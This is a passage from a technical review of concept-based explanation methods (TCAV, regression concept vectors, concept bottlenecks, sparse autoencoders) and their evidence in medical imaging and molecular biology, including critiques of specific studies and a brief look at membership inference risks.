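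Averaging the experts' ratings hides that disagreement. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) keeps it in the training data. Radiologists rate spiculation (spikes radiating from the edge of a nodule) from 1 to 5. Ali and colleagues convert the ratings for each nodule into four fractions, the shares of radiologists who rated it above 1, 2, 3 and 4. If three radiologists answer 2, 3 and 5, the fractions are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If they answer 3, 3 and 4, the fractions are 1, 1, 1/3 and 0. The average rating is 3.33 in both cases, but the fractions show that the first group disagreed more.

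Networks can use features that medicine has no name for. They can estimate a patient's smoking status from a retinal photograph, but no grading scale lists the sign they rely on. Innani and colleagues warn that a fixed list of concepts may also miss patterns made up of several features. Familiar names can mislead too, because a network's concept of "stroma" (the supporting tissue around a tumour) may differ from the pathologist's, and the pathologist could not tell this from the label on the screen.

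### Lesions and laser scars in retinopathy

*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) describes how Kim and colleagues used TCAV to test a retinopathy network on concepts that included microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment of the retina. For some grades, the concepts that influenced the network's predictions were the ones a doctor would expect. The exception was grade 1, for which aneurysms scored high, and this pointed to a real fault in the network.

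Explanations that agree with medical knowledge also deserve suspicion. Doctors use this laser treatment mainly for advanced disease, so the scars are a good clue to a high grade, but they appear only after a doctor has diagnosed and treated the patient. A network that relied on them could do well on a test set full of treated patients and still miss untreated ones, who need the diagnosis more. Comparing the network's accuracy on severe cases with and without scars could show whether this happens, which a high TCAV score for laser scars can't do.

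Because TCAV leaves the network unchanged, the explanation costs no accuracy. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the test on a second hospital's photographs.

Some later summaries overstate the result. TCAV's score describes a whole disease grade. But *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2020) says that TCAV successfully detected microaneurysms and aneurysms in the retina, which a reader could take to mean that TCAV finds lesions in a patient's photograph.

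### Cell nuclei that vary by degree

*Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that many clinical concepts, such as texture and shape, need a continuous scale. The nuclei of cancer cells, for example, can be slightly or greatly enlarged, whereas a microaneurysm is either present or absent. Regression concept vectors (RCVs), which Graziani and colleagues introduced in 2018, provide such a scale by replacing TCAV's classifier with a regression.

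The user first measures the concept in each image, for instance the average area of the nuclei, and then fits

**m ≈ w · a + b**

where m is the measurement, a is the activation, and w and b are the fitted weights and constant. Scaled to length 1, w is the RCV. It points in the direction in which the measured value grows. The sensitivity S is the same as in TCAV, with the RCV in place of the CAV.

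Suppose a layer produces two numbers, and four tissue samples have the activations (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). Their nuclei have average areas of 30, 40, 30 and 40 square micrometres. The regression gives an area of 20 + 10 × (first number), so the RCV is (1, 0). If the gradient of the tumour score for one sample is (0.3, −0.5), that sample's sensitivity is 0.3, so a small step towards larger nuclei would raise the tumour score.

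To summarise many samples, Graziani and colleagues use

**relevance = R² × (mean of S) / (standard deviation of S)**

where R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression explains. A concept gets a high relevance only if the layer represents it well and the network responds to it consistently. With R² = 0.8, sensitivities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give a relevance of 2.4. Sensitivities of −0.4, 0.3 and 1.0 have the same mean but give only 0.34. A negative relevance means that higher values of the concept lower the tumour score.

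A weakness of the formula is that it gives tiny sensitivities a huge relevance if they are all nearly equal. If the last layer computes a plain weighted sum, the gradient there is the same for every sample, so the standard deviation of the sensitivities is zero and the relevance is undefined.

Graziani and colleagues applied RCVs to a network that detects tumour tissue in lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The network's early layers already represented most of the relevant features, including the area and contrast of the nuclei. The texture of the nuclei affected the tumour score. These results are plausible because pathologists use such features too. But contrast also depends on the scanner and on how strongly a laboratory stains its slides. If tumour samples came disproportionately from a laboratory with darker staining, contrast would look relevant because of the staining rather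 than the tumour. Repeating the analysis on slides from several laboratories would help, but Innani and colleagues report that pathology studies rarely test whether explanations hold across hospitals, scanners and stains.

RCVs don't alter the network either, so they don't reduce its accuracy. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* also describes a later metric, Uniform unit Ball surface Sampling, which is meant to make explanations of continuous features independent of the choice of layer.

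### Lung nodules on CT

In September 2026, Ali and colleagues published an unusually well-tested medical model with built-in concepts. They trained it on LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of CT scans in which several radiologists rated each nodule's malignancy and described eight of its features. The radiologists scored six features from 1 to 5: subtlety (how easily a reader can spot the nodule), sphericity, margin, lobulation, spiculation and texture. They assigned categories for the other two, internal structure and calcification.

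Ali and colleagues counted nodules with an average malignancy rating of 2 or less as benign and those with 4 or more as malignant, and left out the rest. This removed 1,558 of 2,664 nodules, including the doubtful ones for which a radiologist would most want help. The remaining labels are opinions, not biopsy results, from the same radiologists who rated the concepts. A radiologist who suspects cancer may be more likely to see spikes, which would make spiculation look more diagnostic than it is.

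The model is a hybrid and not a strict bottleneck. It computes

**malignancy score = (score from image features) + g × (score from concepts)**

where g is a learned weight that starts at about 0.35. The image features have no names, so they work like the side channels described earlier.

Ali and colleagues trained several versions of the model and compared them on 162 validation nodules to find out what each part contributed. AUC is the chance that a version scores a random malignant nodule higher than a random benign one. The last column shows how many of the 114 benign nodules each version wrongly flags as malignant when it finds 44 of the 48 malignant ones.

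| Version | AUC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full hybrid model | 0.952 | 12 |
| Image features only | 0.953 | 10 |
| Concepts only | 0.944 | 22 |
| No training on concept labels | 0.906 | 31 |

The concepts-only version comes closest to a strict bottleneck, and it produced about twice as many false alarms as the version that ignored the concept score. Training on the concept labels still seemed to help, since the version trained without them had the worst result in the table. This training may have led the network to represent features of the nodule that also help to predict malignancy. But Ali and colleagues trained each version only once, and the differences between the first two rows are too small to support a conclusion.

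They then tested whether the finished model used its concepts. On 158 new nodules from the same collection, they replaced the predicted concept values with zeros, average values, the values of other nodules, or the radiologists' own ratings. None of these replacements changed any diagnosis. The largest average change in the predicted probability of cancer was about 0.0025, and using the radiologists' ratings changed it by 0.0003. A radiologist who corrected a wrong spiculation rating would therefore see practically the same result. Ali and colleagues conclude that unnamed image features dominate the decision, and that the model is better described as concept-guided than as a strict concept bottleneck.

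The predicted concepts were also only moderately accurate. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 for subtlety and 0.52 for spiculation, but only 0.23 for texture and 0.19 for sphericity. Simpler measures would have made the predictions look more accurate. For sphericity, 94% of the predictions were within one point of the radiologists' rating, which is easy to achieve if most nodules have similar ratings. Accuracy was 100% for internal structure because all the test nodules belonged to the same category. For calcification, it was 90% overall but 45% when averaged over the categories.

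A heatmap would not have been a safe alternative. Ali and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, by blurring the parts of the scan it marked as most important. The model's output fell no faster than when they blurred parts at random. When they started from a blurred scan and restored the marked parts first, the output recovered more slowly than when they restored parts in random order.

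The biggest problem appeared when Ali and colleagues ran the same model on LNDb, a separate collection of scans from different patients, without retraining it or changing the threshold.

| | LIDC-IDRI test set | LNDb |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant nodules found | 41 of 47 | 47 of 74 |
| Benign nodules cleared | 97 of 111 | 384 of 462 |
| Accuracy | 87.3% | 80.4% |
| AUC | 0.944 | 0.787 |

The model's accuracy on LNDb was 80.4%, lower than the 86.2% it would have scored by calling every nodule benign. Only 47 of the 125 nodules it flagged were malignant. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cite a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. AUC fell by 0.05 on average when models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol were applied to another, compared with a fall of about 0.16 in the lung study.

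Errors in the labels may explain part of the drop. Of the 27 nodules labeled malignant that the model missed in LNDb, 24 had an average rating of exactly 4, and 20 were rated by only one radiologist. Some of them may not have been cancer. Without biopsies, nobody can tell how many of the errors were the model's rather than the radiologists'.

### Skin lesions

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) describes a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. Dermatologists labelled the training images with the features they use in practice, such as an irregular pigment network. For a new lesion, the system names the features it recognises, marks where they are, and gives a diagnosis.

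The system that used named features was about as accurate as an ordinary network trained only on the diagnoses. In the lung study, by contrast, relying on concepts alone doubled the false alarms. One possible reason for the difference is that dermatologists chose the features specifically to separate these two diagnoses, while the radiologists' ratings describe nodules more generally. The task was also narrower than clinical practice, because many skin lesions are neither moles nor melanomas. The test images came from the same public collection as the training images, so the result doesn't show how the system would perform on another hospital's patients.

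### Widely recommended, rarely used

Concept methods are rare even in fields that seem to suit them. Innani and colleagues describe TCAV and bottleneck models as underused in pathology. Their examples include a TCAV study of breast tissue and a bottleneck model that grades prostate cancer from named gland patterns, but most of the studies they list use heatmaps or attention maps. Sparse autoencoders have hardly been used in the field, although they could in principle find features that a pathologist would recognise, without anyone labelling those features first.

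Concept-based methods are almost absent from brain imaging. Rahman and colleagues reviewed about 409 studies from 2017 to 2025 that explained neural networks for brain images, and found none that used concept-based explanations. They suspect that the need to supply example images of each concept has held these methods back in medical imaging. In brain imaging, the lack of established visual concepts may matter even more. A radiologist can collect scans of spiculated nodules, but psychiatrists have no comparable list of visible signs for most mental disorders. Methods that discover concepts would suit such a field better than TCAV.

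Borra and colleagues list saliency maps, class activation maps and feature attribution as typical ways to explain deep networks across cancer imaging, but none of these methods identifies a concept.

Regulation gives developers little reason to change. Innani and colleagues report that neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor the European approval process specifies what counts as sufficient evidence of explainability. They also cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that judged good performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers, but only recommended explainability. Those priorities are defensible, because the lung model failed on new scans and a better explanation would not have made its predictions there more accurate.

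### What five gastroenterologists thought

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) asked five experienced gastroenterologists to judge several explanations of a network that sorts images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. The network was 95.3% accurate on images from its original sources and 88.0% accurate on a test set that included images from other datasets. The doctors were less convinced than Innani and colleagues, who expect concept-based explanations to be more useful in the clinic than heatmaps.

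The doctors saw ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps, TCAV scores, and separate heatmaps for the concepts "polyp" and "instrument". They also saw prototype maps, which group images by the concepts that influenced the prediction and show a typical image for each group.

| Explanation | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heatmap | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Heatmap for each concept | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 0 | 2 |
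| Prototype map | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Doctors generally found prototype maps hard to interpret, and one of the four positive opinions on them applied only to developing the model. Most doctors wanted a single, simple explanation during an examination, but they disagreed on which one. One doctor preferred ordinary heatmaps for finding an abnormality and concept heatmaps for characterising it. Another wanted no explanations during a procedure and thought they would be more useful to scientists.

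A doctor also warned that clinicians may lose trust in a correct prediction if the explanation highlights something they consider irrelevant. Better design may not solve this problem, because an explanation that always matched a clinician's expectations would avoid it but could hide a real difference between how the clinician and the network reach their answers.

The TCAV result was less informative than it looked. "Polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones, as the doctors expected. But every abnormal image in that test set contained a polyp and no normal image did, so the concept almost duplicated the class label. The doctors would have learned more from a finer concept, such as the surface pattern of a polyp.

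The prototype maps were useful for finding faults before the system reached a clinic, even though doctors did not want to read them during an examination. One group of normal images shared the insertion tube or the small green picture that shows the position of the endoscope. One group of abnormal images showed polyps that had been dyed blue. Dye, like laser scars in the retina, is a trace of something a doctor has already done, so a network that relies on it may miss polyps that nobody has noticed yet.

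Based on the opinions of five doctors, Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations don't yet meet the requirements for clinical use. They did not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's diagnoses, confidence or trust, and some of the doctors found the example images too small to judge.

### Accuracy, confidence and trust

Chanda and colleagues measured these effects with more than 100 dermatologists. They first diagnosed images of skin lesions on their own, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation.

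The system's diagnosis alone raised the dermatologists' balanced accuracy from about 66% to 72%. Adding the explanation raised it to about 73%, a further increase that was not statistically significant. But the explanation did significantly increase the dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system.

Higher confidence helps if clinicians gain it mainly on the diagnoses they get right. Suppose a dermatologist diagnoses 100 lesions and gets 73 right with or without the explanation. If the explanation makes her more confident about those 73 and less confident about the other 27, she will know better when to ask for a second opinion. If it makes her more confident about all 100, she will ask less often, and some of the 27 patients will be worse off. Her average confidence rises in the second case and may also rise in the first, so researchers should report confidence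 separately for right and wrong diagnoses. They should also report trust in the system separately for cases where the system was right and where it was wrong.

The fixed order of the phases is another reason for caution. The dermatologists had already used the system once before they saw explanations, and familiarity alone could have increased their trust. Showing some of them the explanations first would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of familiarity.

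### Whether explanations help people predict a model

A doctor who understands a network should be able to predict what it will do with a new patient. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) applied this test to several heatmap methods, with 1,150 participants recruited from the general public. Participants saw a network's answers together with explanations, then had to predict its answers for new images without explanations. A control group learned from the answers alone.

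The results depended on the task. Some heatmaps helped participants when a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and some helped when a network classified leaves in a way participants did not already know. On a set of ordinary photographs with easily confused classes, no heatmap method did better than the control. A heatmap can show that a network relies on the snow instead of the animal, but it helps people little when two classes differ in what is present and not in where it is.

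That suggests concepts should help where heatmaps fail. The developers of CRAFT, the matrix factorisation method described earlier, ran the same three tests with discovered concepts. Participants predicted the network's behaviour better in the first two, but the concepts did not help with the photographs either. Naming what a network responds to is therefore not always enough, and a readable explanation needs this kind of test before anyone claims that it improves understanding.

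Doctors might do better than the public because they know the concepts and the images, or worse because they assume that the network reasons as they do. Researchers could adapt the test to the lung model by showing radiologists nodules with the model's predicted concepts and diagnoses, then asking them to predict its diagnoses for new nodules. Since the concepts hardly affect that model's output, radiologists who relied on them could learn the wrong rule.

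### Corrections by software and by doctors

In the medical studies described so far, software corrected the concepts. It replaced values in Koh and colleagues' knee model, Storås and Sundgaard's retinal model and the lung model with the dataset's labels. These simulations show how a model responds to a perfect correction, but not what happens when a doctor decides whether to change a value.

Suppose a model is right about spiculation in 170 of 200 nodules. A simulated correction fixes all 30 errors. A radiologist who agrees with the reference label 90% of the time, and who judges every nodule independently of the model, would fix 27 errors but introduce 17 new ones, leaving 180 correct values. If she agreed with the reference label less than 85% of the time, her corrections would, on average, introduce more errors than they fixed.

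In practice, a radiologist would probably change only values that look clearly wrong, which would avoid some of the new errors. She might also accept a plausible wrong value because the system had suggested it. Both effects depend on how the program presents the concepts and how much time she has, which a simulation doesn't include. Radiologists also disagree about many of these features, so what counts as a correction depends partly on who makes it.

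A real trial would have to compare three groups of doctors: those who can correct the concepts, those who see the same concepts but can't change them, and those who see only the model's diagnosis. It should record how long the corrections took, how many were right, and whether the final diagnosis improved. Without the second group, researchers could not tell whether any benefit came from correcting the concepts or from looking more carefully at the nodule.

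Concept predictions might help radiologists spot wrong diagnoses even when correcting the concepts has no effect. In the lung study, the average concept error was 0.182 for misdiagnosed nodules and 0.130 for correctly diagnosed ones, so a radiologist who sees several obviously wrong concepts might treat the diagnosis with caution. However, the correlation between concept error and diagnostic error was only 0.32, so sensible-looking concepts would not be a reason to trust the diagnosis.

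### What explanations can reveal about patients

Explanations give outsiders more information about a model, and some of it may concern the patients in the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a patient's image tries to find out whether it was used to train the model. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, a successful attack reveals the patient's diagnosis.

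Such attacks work because networks often behave differently on the images they were trained on. A network might give an average confidence of 0.99 for training images and 0.90 for new ones, so an attacker could guess that any image above 0.95 was in the training set. More advanced attackers train a copy of the network on similar data, learn how its outputs differ between training images and new ones, and use those differences to guess which images the original was trained on. An explanation gives the attacker more numbers that may differ in this way.

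Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023), in *Translating theory into practice*, tested whether concept explanations make these attacks easier, using three types of network, each trained on skin lesions, retinal photographs and artificial images. In theory, concept explanations could make a system up to 16% more vulnerable than heatmap-style explanations do, but in more realistic attacks the added risk was negligible. The 16% is an upper limit from conditions that favour the attacker, so it can help in deciding how cautious to be but doesn't estimate the risk in a hospital.

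They also tested differential privacy, a standard defence that limits how much any one patient can influence a model. Training adds random noise so that, for two datasets D and D′ that differ by one patient,

**P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ**

where M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, a result that has a 10% chance without a particular patient has at most an 11.1% chance with that patient.

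The defence made it harder to compute useful concept activation vectors, presumably because the noise disturbs the activations from which they are learned. It also failed to stop attacks in some less favourable conditions and could even make the models more vulnerable. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding noise during training will protect both the patients and the explanations. Lucieri and colleagues call for concept methods that are themselves differentially private.

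Prototype maps and lists of the images that most strongly activate an SAE feature expose patients more directly, because they show actual training images. A viewer can learn that those patients were in the dataset without a statistical attack. Lucieri and colleagues note that replacing such images with artificial ones has had drawbacks in medical use. A simpler precaution is to show only images from patients who have agreed to it, though that may leave no example for a rare lesion.

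## Uses in molecular and cell biology

Biologists can rarely check a concept by looking at the input, as a doctor can with a photograph. A network receives a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and nobody can tell by eye which of several hundred letters help to hold a zinc ion. A genome is a far longer string, and a cell's gene activity is a list of thousands of genes with a measured level for each.

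Researchers name the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by comparing them with entries in biological databases. UniProt, a protein database, records which positions in a protein bind a metal or sit in a membrane. Gene Ontology lists the processes that each gene takes part in, such as DNA repair. A feature that is active mostly at zinc-binding positions gets the name "zinc binding". If a feature matches no entry, researchers can't tell from the database whether it is a discovery or an artefact of the SAE.

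### Matching features to known sites

Protein language models learn from large collections of protein sequences, much as language models learn from text. InterPLM, an influential early project, trained SAEs on one such model, ESM-2, and found thousands of features that correspond to binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains, as Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recount in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*.

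Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, reused InterPLM's way of matching features to a database:

1. Scale each feature's activations to run from 0 to 1.
2. For every pair of a feature and a database concept, try a series of thresholds. Each residue (one amino acid in the chain) above the threshold counts as a hit.
3. Compare the hits with the database and compute F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
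4. Keep the best feature for each concept and measure its F1 again on test data.

A feature's F1 score depends on whether recall is measured per residue or per protein. Suppose a binding site has ten residues, and a feature is active on one of them and nowhere else. Its precision is 1. If recall is measured per residue, it is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18. If one hit per protein is enough, recall and F1 are both 1. Counting one hit per protein makes sense for features that mark a whole site with a single activation, but it can also give a perfect score to a sparse, patchy feature.

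Migliorini and colleagues applied the procedure to Boltz-2, a network that predicts the shape of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it (a ligand), and how strongly the two bind. Boltz-2 stores numbers for each residue and also for each pair of residues, so a chain of 300 residues has 90,000 pairs. An ordinary SAE would need a separate set of features for every pair. PairSAE first compresses the table of pairs into a short summary for each residue, then learns one set of features that has to rebuild both kinds of numbers. It rebuilds the pair of residues i and j as

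**ẑᵢⱼ = D_row hᵢ + D_col hⱼ + b**

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the features of the two residues. This keeps the explanation short, but a sum with one term for each residue can't represent anything that depends on the particular combination, such as two residues touching only each other.

The table gives the share of UniProt concepts for which at least one feature or neuron reached an F1 of 0.5.

| Units compared | Recall counts residues | Recall counts complexes |
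|---|---|---|
| Single neurons of ESM-2 | 0.8% | 19.7% |
| PairSAE features, earlier layer of Boltz-2 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| PairSAE features, later layer of Boltz-2 | 24.0% | 49.6% |

The gap is large, but the features come from Boltz-2 and the neurons from ESM-2. Boltz-2 may represent binding sites more clearly than ESM-2 does, with or without an SAE. There were also far more features than neurons, which makes it easier to find a good match among the features. The right comparison would have been with Boltz-2's own neurons.

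In the same study, a weighted sum of 291 features explained about 53% of the variation in the binding strengths that Boltz-2 predicts. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the ligand, where few annotations exist, and Migliorini and colleagues left them unnamed. One of these features was active in complexes with a higher predicted strength. It might mark a chemical group that helps molecules bind, or just large molecules, and comparing ligands of equal size would be a simple way to begin to tell which. In either case, the feature helps explain Boltz-2's predictions, which may differ from measured binding.

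### Zinc or just cysteine

A feature can match a type of site in a protein database merely because it responds to an amino acid that is common at those sites. Proteins usually bind zinc through the amino acids cysteine and histidine. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 residues bind zinc, and that 1,500 of the 100,000 are cysteines, 150 of which bind zinc. If a feature is active on every cysteine, 10% of the residues it is active on bind zinc, which is 50 times the overall rate of 0.2%. A database search would label the feature "zinc binding", even though its activation doesn't help predict which cysteines bind zinc.

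In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) controlled for this by measuring enrichment only among residues of the same kind. They studied 141 rarely active features in one layer of Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2. They gave a language model four stretches of protein on which a feature was active and one on which a different feature was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Seventeen features passed, meaning that the model chose correctly at least half the time.

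The language model mostly relied on which amino acid was highlighted. It was right in 34.3% of trials, when guessing would give 20%, but a rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36.3%. Sixteen of the 17 features would also have passed using that rule. In the 150 trials where the odd one out had the same main amino acid as the others, the language model was right 15% of the time, no better than guessing. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a feature responds to a binding site or any other context.

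Jedryszek and Crook then turned each feature's description into a prediction they could test against the database. Every claim about the amino acid held, as expected, because the language model that wrote the descriptions had seen the highlighted letters. Of the 16 testable claims about context, 11 held against the stricter background. Features described as zinc-binding were 6 to 13 times as common at zinc sites as at other cysteines and histidines. Another feature was active on 9 of the 23 occurrences of a three-letter motif found in kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups). In the proteins that contained this motif, the feature was not active on any histidine outside it.

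These context features also complicate the advice to keep only features that reappear with a new random seed. All four zinc features and the kinase feature fell below the stability cut-off, while features that simply detected an amino acid mostly passed. Filtering by stability first would therefore have discarded the most interesting biology. However, the sample is small, and the researchers chose these rarely active features after an earlier comparison had shown no benefit from stability. They also did not change the zinc features in Boltz-1 and observe the predicted structure, so it remains unclear whether the model uses them.

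### Predicting what a protein does

If SAE features capture real biology, they should help with practical tasks. Hu and colleagues used them to classify enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Enzymes have code numbers in which the first digit gives one of seven broad reaction types and later digits narrow it down. The features came from ESMC, a protein language model with 6 billion parameters. Its public SAE has 16,384 features, 64 of them active for each residue, and GPT-5 agents have described each feature. The agents labeled 2,984 features as ligand-binding sites, 3,096 as structural motifs and 1,189 as catalytic functions.

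Hu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on 3,894 labelled microbial enzymes and tested it on 974 others, assigning each to one of 161 classes defined by the first three digits of the enzyme's classification code. This is task-specific training, although they present the method as needing none. They compared the method with BLASTp, a standard program that finds the most similar known protein, and with a classifier that used only three-letter fragments of the sequence.

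| Method | Right class ranked first | Right class in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Three-letter fragments | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| SAE features, active or not | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| SAE features, strength of activation | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Both kinds of SAE values | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp found no similar protein for 123 of the test enzymes. For these, the simplest SAE version had the right class in its top five 62.1% of the time, which would be useful for the many microbial proteins without a well-studied relative. In a harder test, Hu and colleagues removed a whole class from training and predicted only the broad reaction type. SAE features predicted the right type for 47.7% of the enzymes, compared with 26.6% for three-letter fragments and 14.3% for guessing.

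Other figures in the study are inconsistent. Hu and colleagues break down the top-five accuracy by how closely each protein resembles the training set. Weighted by the sizes of those groups, the results for the simplest SAE version average about 70%, but the table reports 88.5%. In the least similar group, SAE features scored 65.6% and BLASTp scored 92.6% on the proteins for which it found a match. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the claim that the features are especially good on unfamiliar proteins is unreliable.

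The study also did not test ESMC's original activations, which may well predict the class at least as accurately, so it is unclear whether the SAE improved the predictions. The SAE does add a description for each feature behind a prediction. The description of the most informative feature for hydrolases, which split molecules with water, mentions the catalytic site typical of many such enzymes. But knowing this feature removes only about 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase (mutual information 0.025). A biologist who saw the description next to a prediction could easily overestimate how much the feature contributed to it. Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 poorly understood groups of proteins that may be enzymes, but they found these by searching for words such as "kinase" in the names of known protein domains, without using the SAE features.

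Protein engineers often have only a few measurements of altered versions of a familiar protein. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) trained a separate SAE for each of six laboratory datasets, using ESM-2 fine-tuned on relatives of the protein. They then fitted a linear predictor to as few as 8 measured variants. SAE features beat ESM-2's own activations and output scores in 58% of the tasks, but the size of the benefit varied. When predicting the brightness of a fluorescent protein from 24 measurements, SAE features had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the measured values, compared with 0.26 for ESM-2's activations and 0.43 for its output scores.

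Tsui and colleagues also designed new variants by amplifying the most predictive features and using ESM-2 to generate the altered sequence. In five of the six datasets, another neural network scored the designs, so good scores may partly reflect that network's errors. The sixth dataset contained laboratory measurements for every combination of amino acids at four positions. The best SAE design scored 3.89 on this dataset, compared with 1.69 for the best design from ESM-2 alone and 3.61 for the best of 50 random variants. The difference was larger on average, with the SAE designs scoring 0.67 and the random variants 0.33. This is a modest practical gain, and it doesn't require knowing what the features mean.

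### Supplying the names during training

ProtSAE reverses the usual order and gives some entries their names before training. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *ProtSAE*, reserve one entry for each concept from an annotated set of proteins and leave the other entries free. Training minimises

**L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ L_annot + λ₂ L_axiom**

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. L_annot is the error of a linear classifier that predicts the named concepts from the activation. The direction it learns becomes the direction of the reserved entry. L_axiom penalises violations of known relations between concepts. For example, every protein that binds zinc also binds a metal, so the zinc-binding concept has to lie inside the metal-binding concept.

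The reconstruction error is allowed to change the length of a reserved direction but not where it points. When Liu and colleagues lifted that restriction, reconstruction improved slightly, but the reserved entries became much worse at detecting their concepts. This fits the earlier evidence that good reconstruction and meaningful features are separate goals. The free entries also tended to contribute most of the reconstructed activation. To counter this, ProtSAE raises a reserved entry to at least the average of the free ones whenever the classifier detects its concept. When an entry contributes to the reconstruction because it was raised in this way, its contribution is not evidence that ESM-2 itself relies on the concept.

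The team compared how well the methods predicted protein functions, using a maximum F-measure on which 1 is perfect. A classifier using the features of an ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.444, while one using ESM-2's original activations scored 0.537, so the ordinary SAE had lost information about these functions. ProtSAE scored 0.579. On another measure, which reflects precision across all thresholds, the original activations scored 0.522 and ProtSAE scored 0.487. ProtSAE is therefore a good choice for monitoring or adjusting functions on a known list. It helps less with discovery, because its reserved entries can only represent what biologists have already annotated.

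### RNA and DNA

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block that folds back on itself. Two stretches that pair up form a stem, and the bend at the end of a stem is a hairpin loop. In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) trained SAEs with 10,240 entries on six layers of RiNALMo, an RNA language model. GPT-5 then labeled each feature using statistics, examples with their folded structure, and a list of known motifs.

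The evidence for some labels is weak. Two features are labeled "stem helix" because about 55% and 50% of their active positions, respectively, lie in stems. If stems make up half of a typical RNA molecule in the dataset, these features show little or no preference for them. A feature with nearly 100% of its active positions in hairpin loops is more convincing. Labels can also be confounded, as with cysteine and zinc. The building blocks G and C pair strongly and so are common in stems, so a feature for G and C would look like a feature for stems.

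Kim and Nam describe their method as exploratory and warn that, without outside labels, one can't tell whether a feature marks a real motif, something correlated with it, or noise. The problem is worse in long molecules, where an isolated spike of activity may be a short motif or an effect of the chosen threshold. They propose masking the suspected motif and checking how the model responds.

Researchers have also trained SAEs on Evo 2, a model of DNA from all domains of life. Migliorini and colleagues list Evo 2 among the networks with interpretable SAE features. The natural reference for checking these features is a map of the genome that marks where genes and their parts begin and end. The map gives exact positions to test, but researchers would still need to compare a gene-boundary feature's activity at boundaries with its activity at other positions that have similar letters around them.

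### Two models of the cell

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) is the most extensive test of what SAE features mean in biology. It examines whether two foundation models, Geneformer and scGPT, had learned which genes control which, or only which genes tend to be active together. Each model learned from roughly 30 million cells. Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the activity levels.

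The difference between co-expression and regulation matters to anyone using such a model to choose a drug target. A transcription factor is a protein that raises or lowers the activity of other genes. Suppose a factor switches on genes A and B. All three rise and fall together across millions of cells, a pattern called co-expression, so a network can predict any one of them from the others. Regulation has a direction, which shows up only when someone intervenes. Lowering the factor lowers A and B, but lowering A does not change the factor or B.

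Kendiukhov trained a TopK SAE on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, with four features per activation dimension and 32 features active at a time. The Geneformer SAEs were trained on 2,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia cell line, and the scGPT SAEs on 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells. To label each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested them for enrichment against the entries of five databases. For example, a feature whose top genes include CDK1 and CDC20 matches entries on cell division.

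| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Dictionary entries per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Features active at least once | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with a database match | 52.4% | 31.0% |

The totals depend more on the SAEs than on the cells. The SAEs have 4,608 dictionary entries for each of 18 layers, or 82,944 in all, and only 419 of these never became active, so a larger dictionary would probably have produced a larger count. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer packs at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70, but this ratio divides the features of all 18 layers by the width of one. Within a single layer the ratio is 4, which was a setting of the SAE.

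A similar problem affects the finding that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are invisible to singular value decomposition, an older method that finds the main directions of variation. Kendiukhov compared thousands of features per layer with only the top 50 directions. Even if each direction had matched one feature, about 99% would still have counted as invisible. The match rates of the two models are not directly comparable either, because their SAEs were trained on different cells.

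### Switching features off

Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer uses its features by setting each of 50 well-annotated features in the twelfth of its 18 layers to zero in 200 cells, then running the remaining layers. The median ratio of the change in output at the genes named in a feature's annotation to the change at all other genes was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2.

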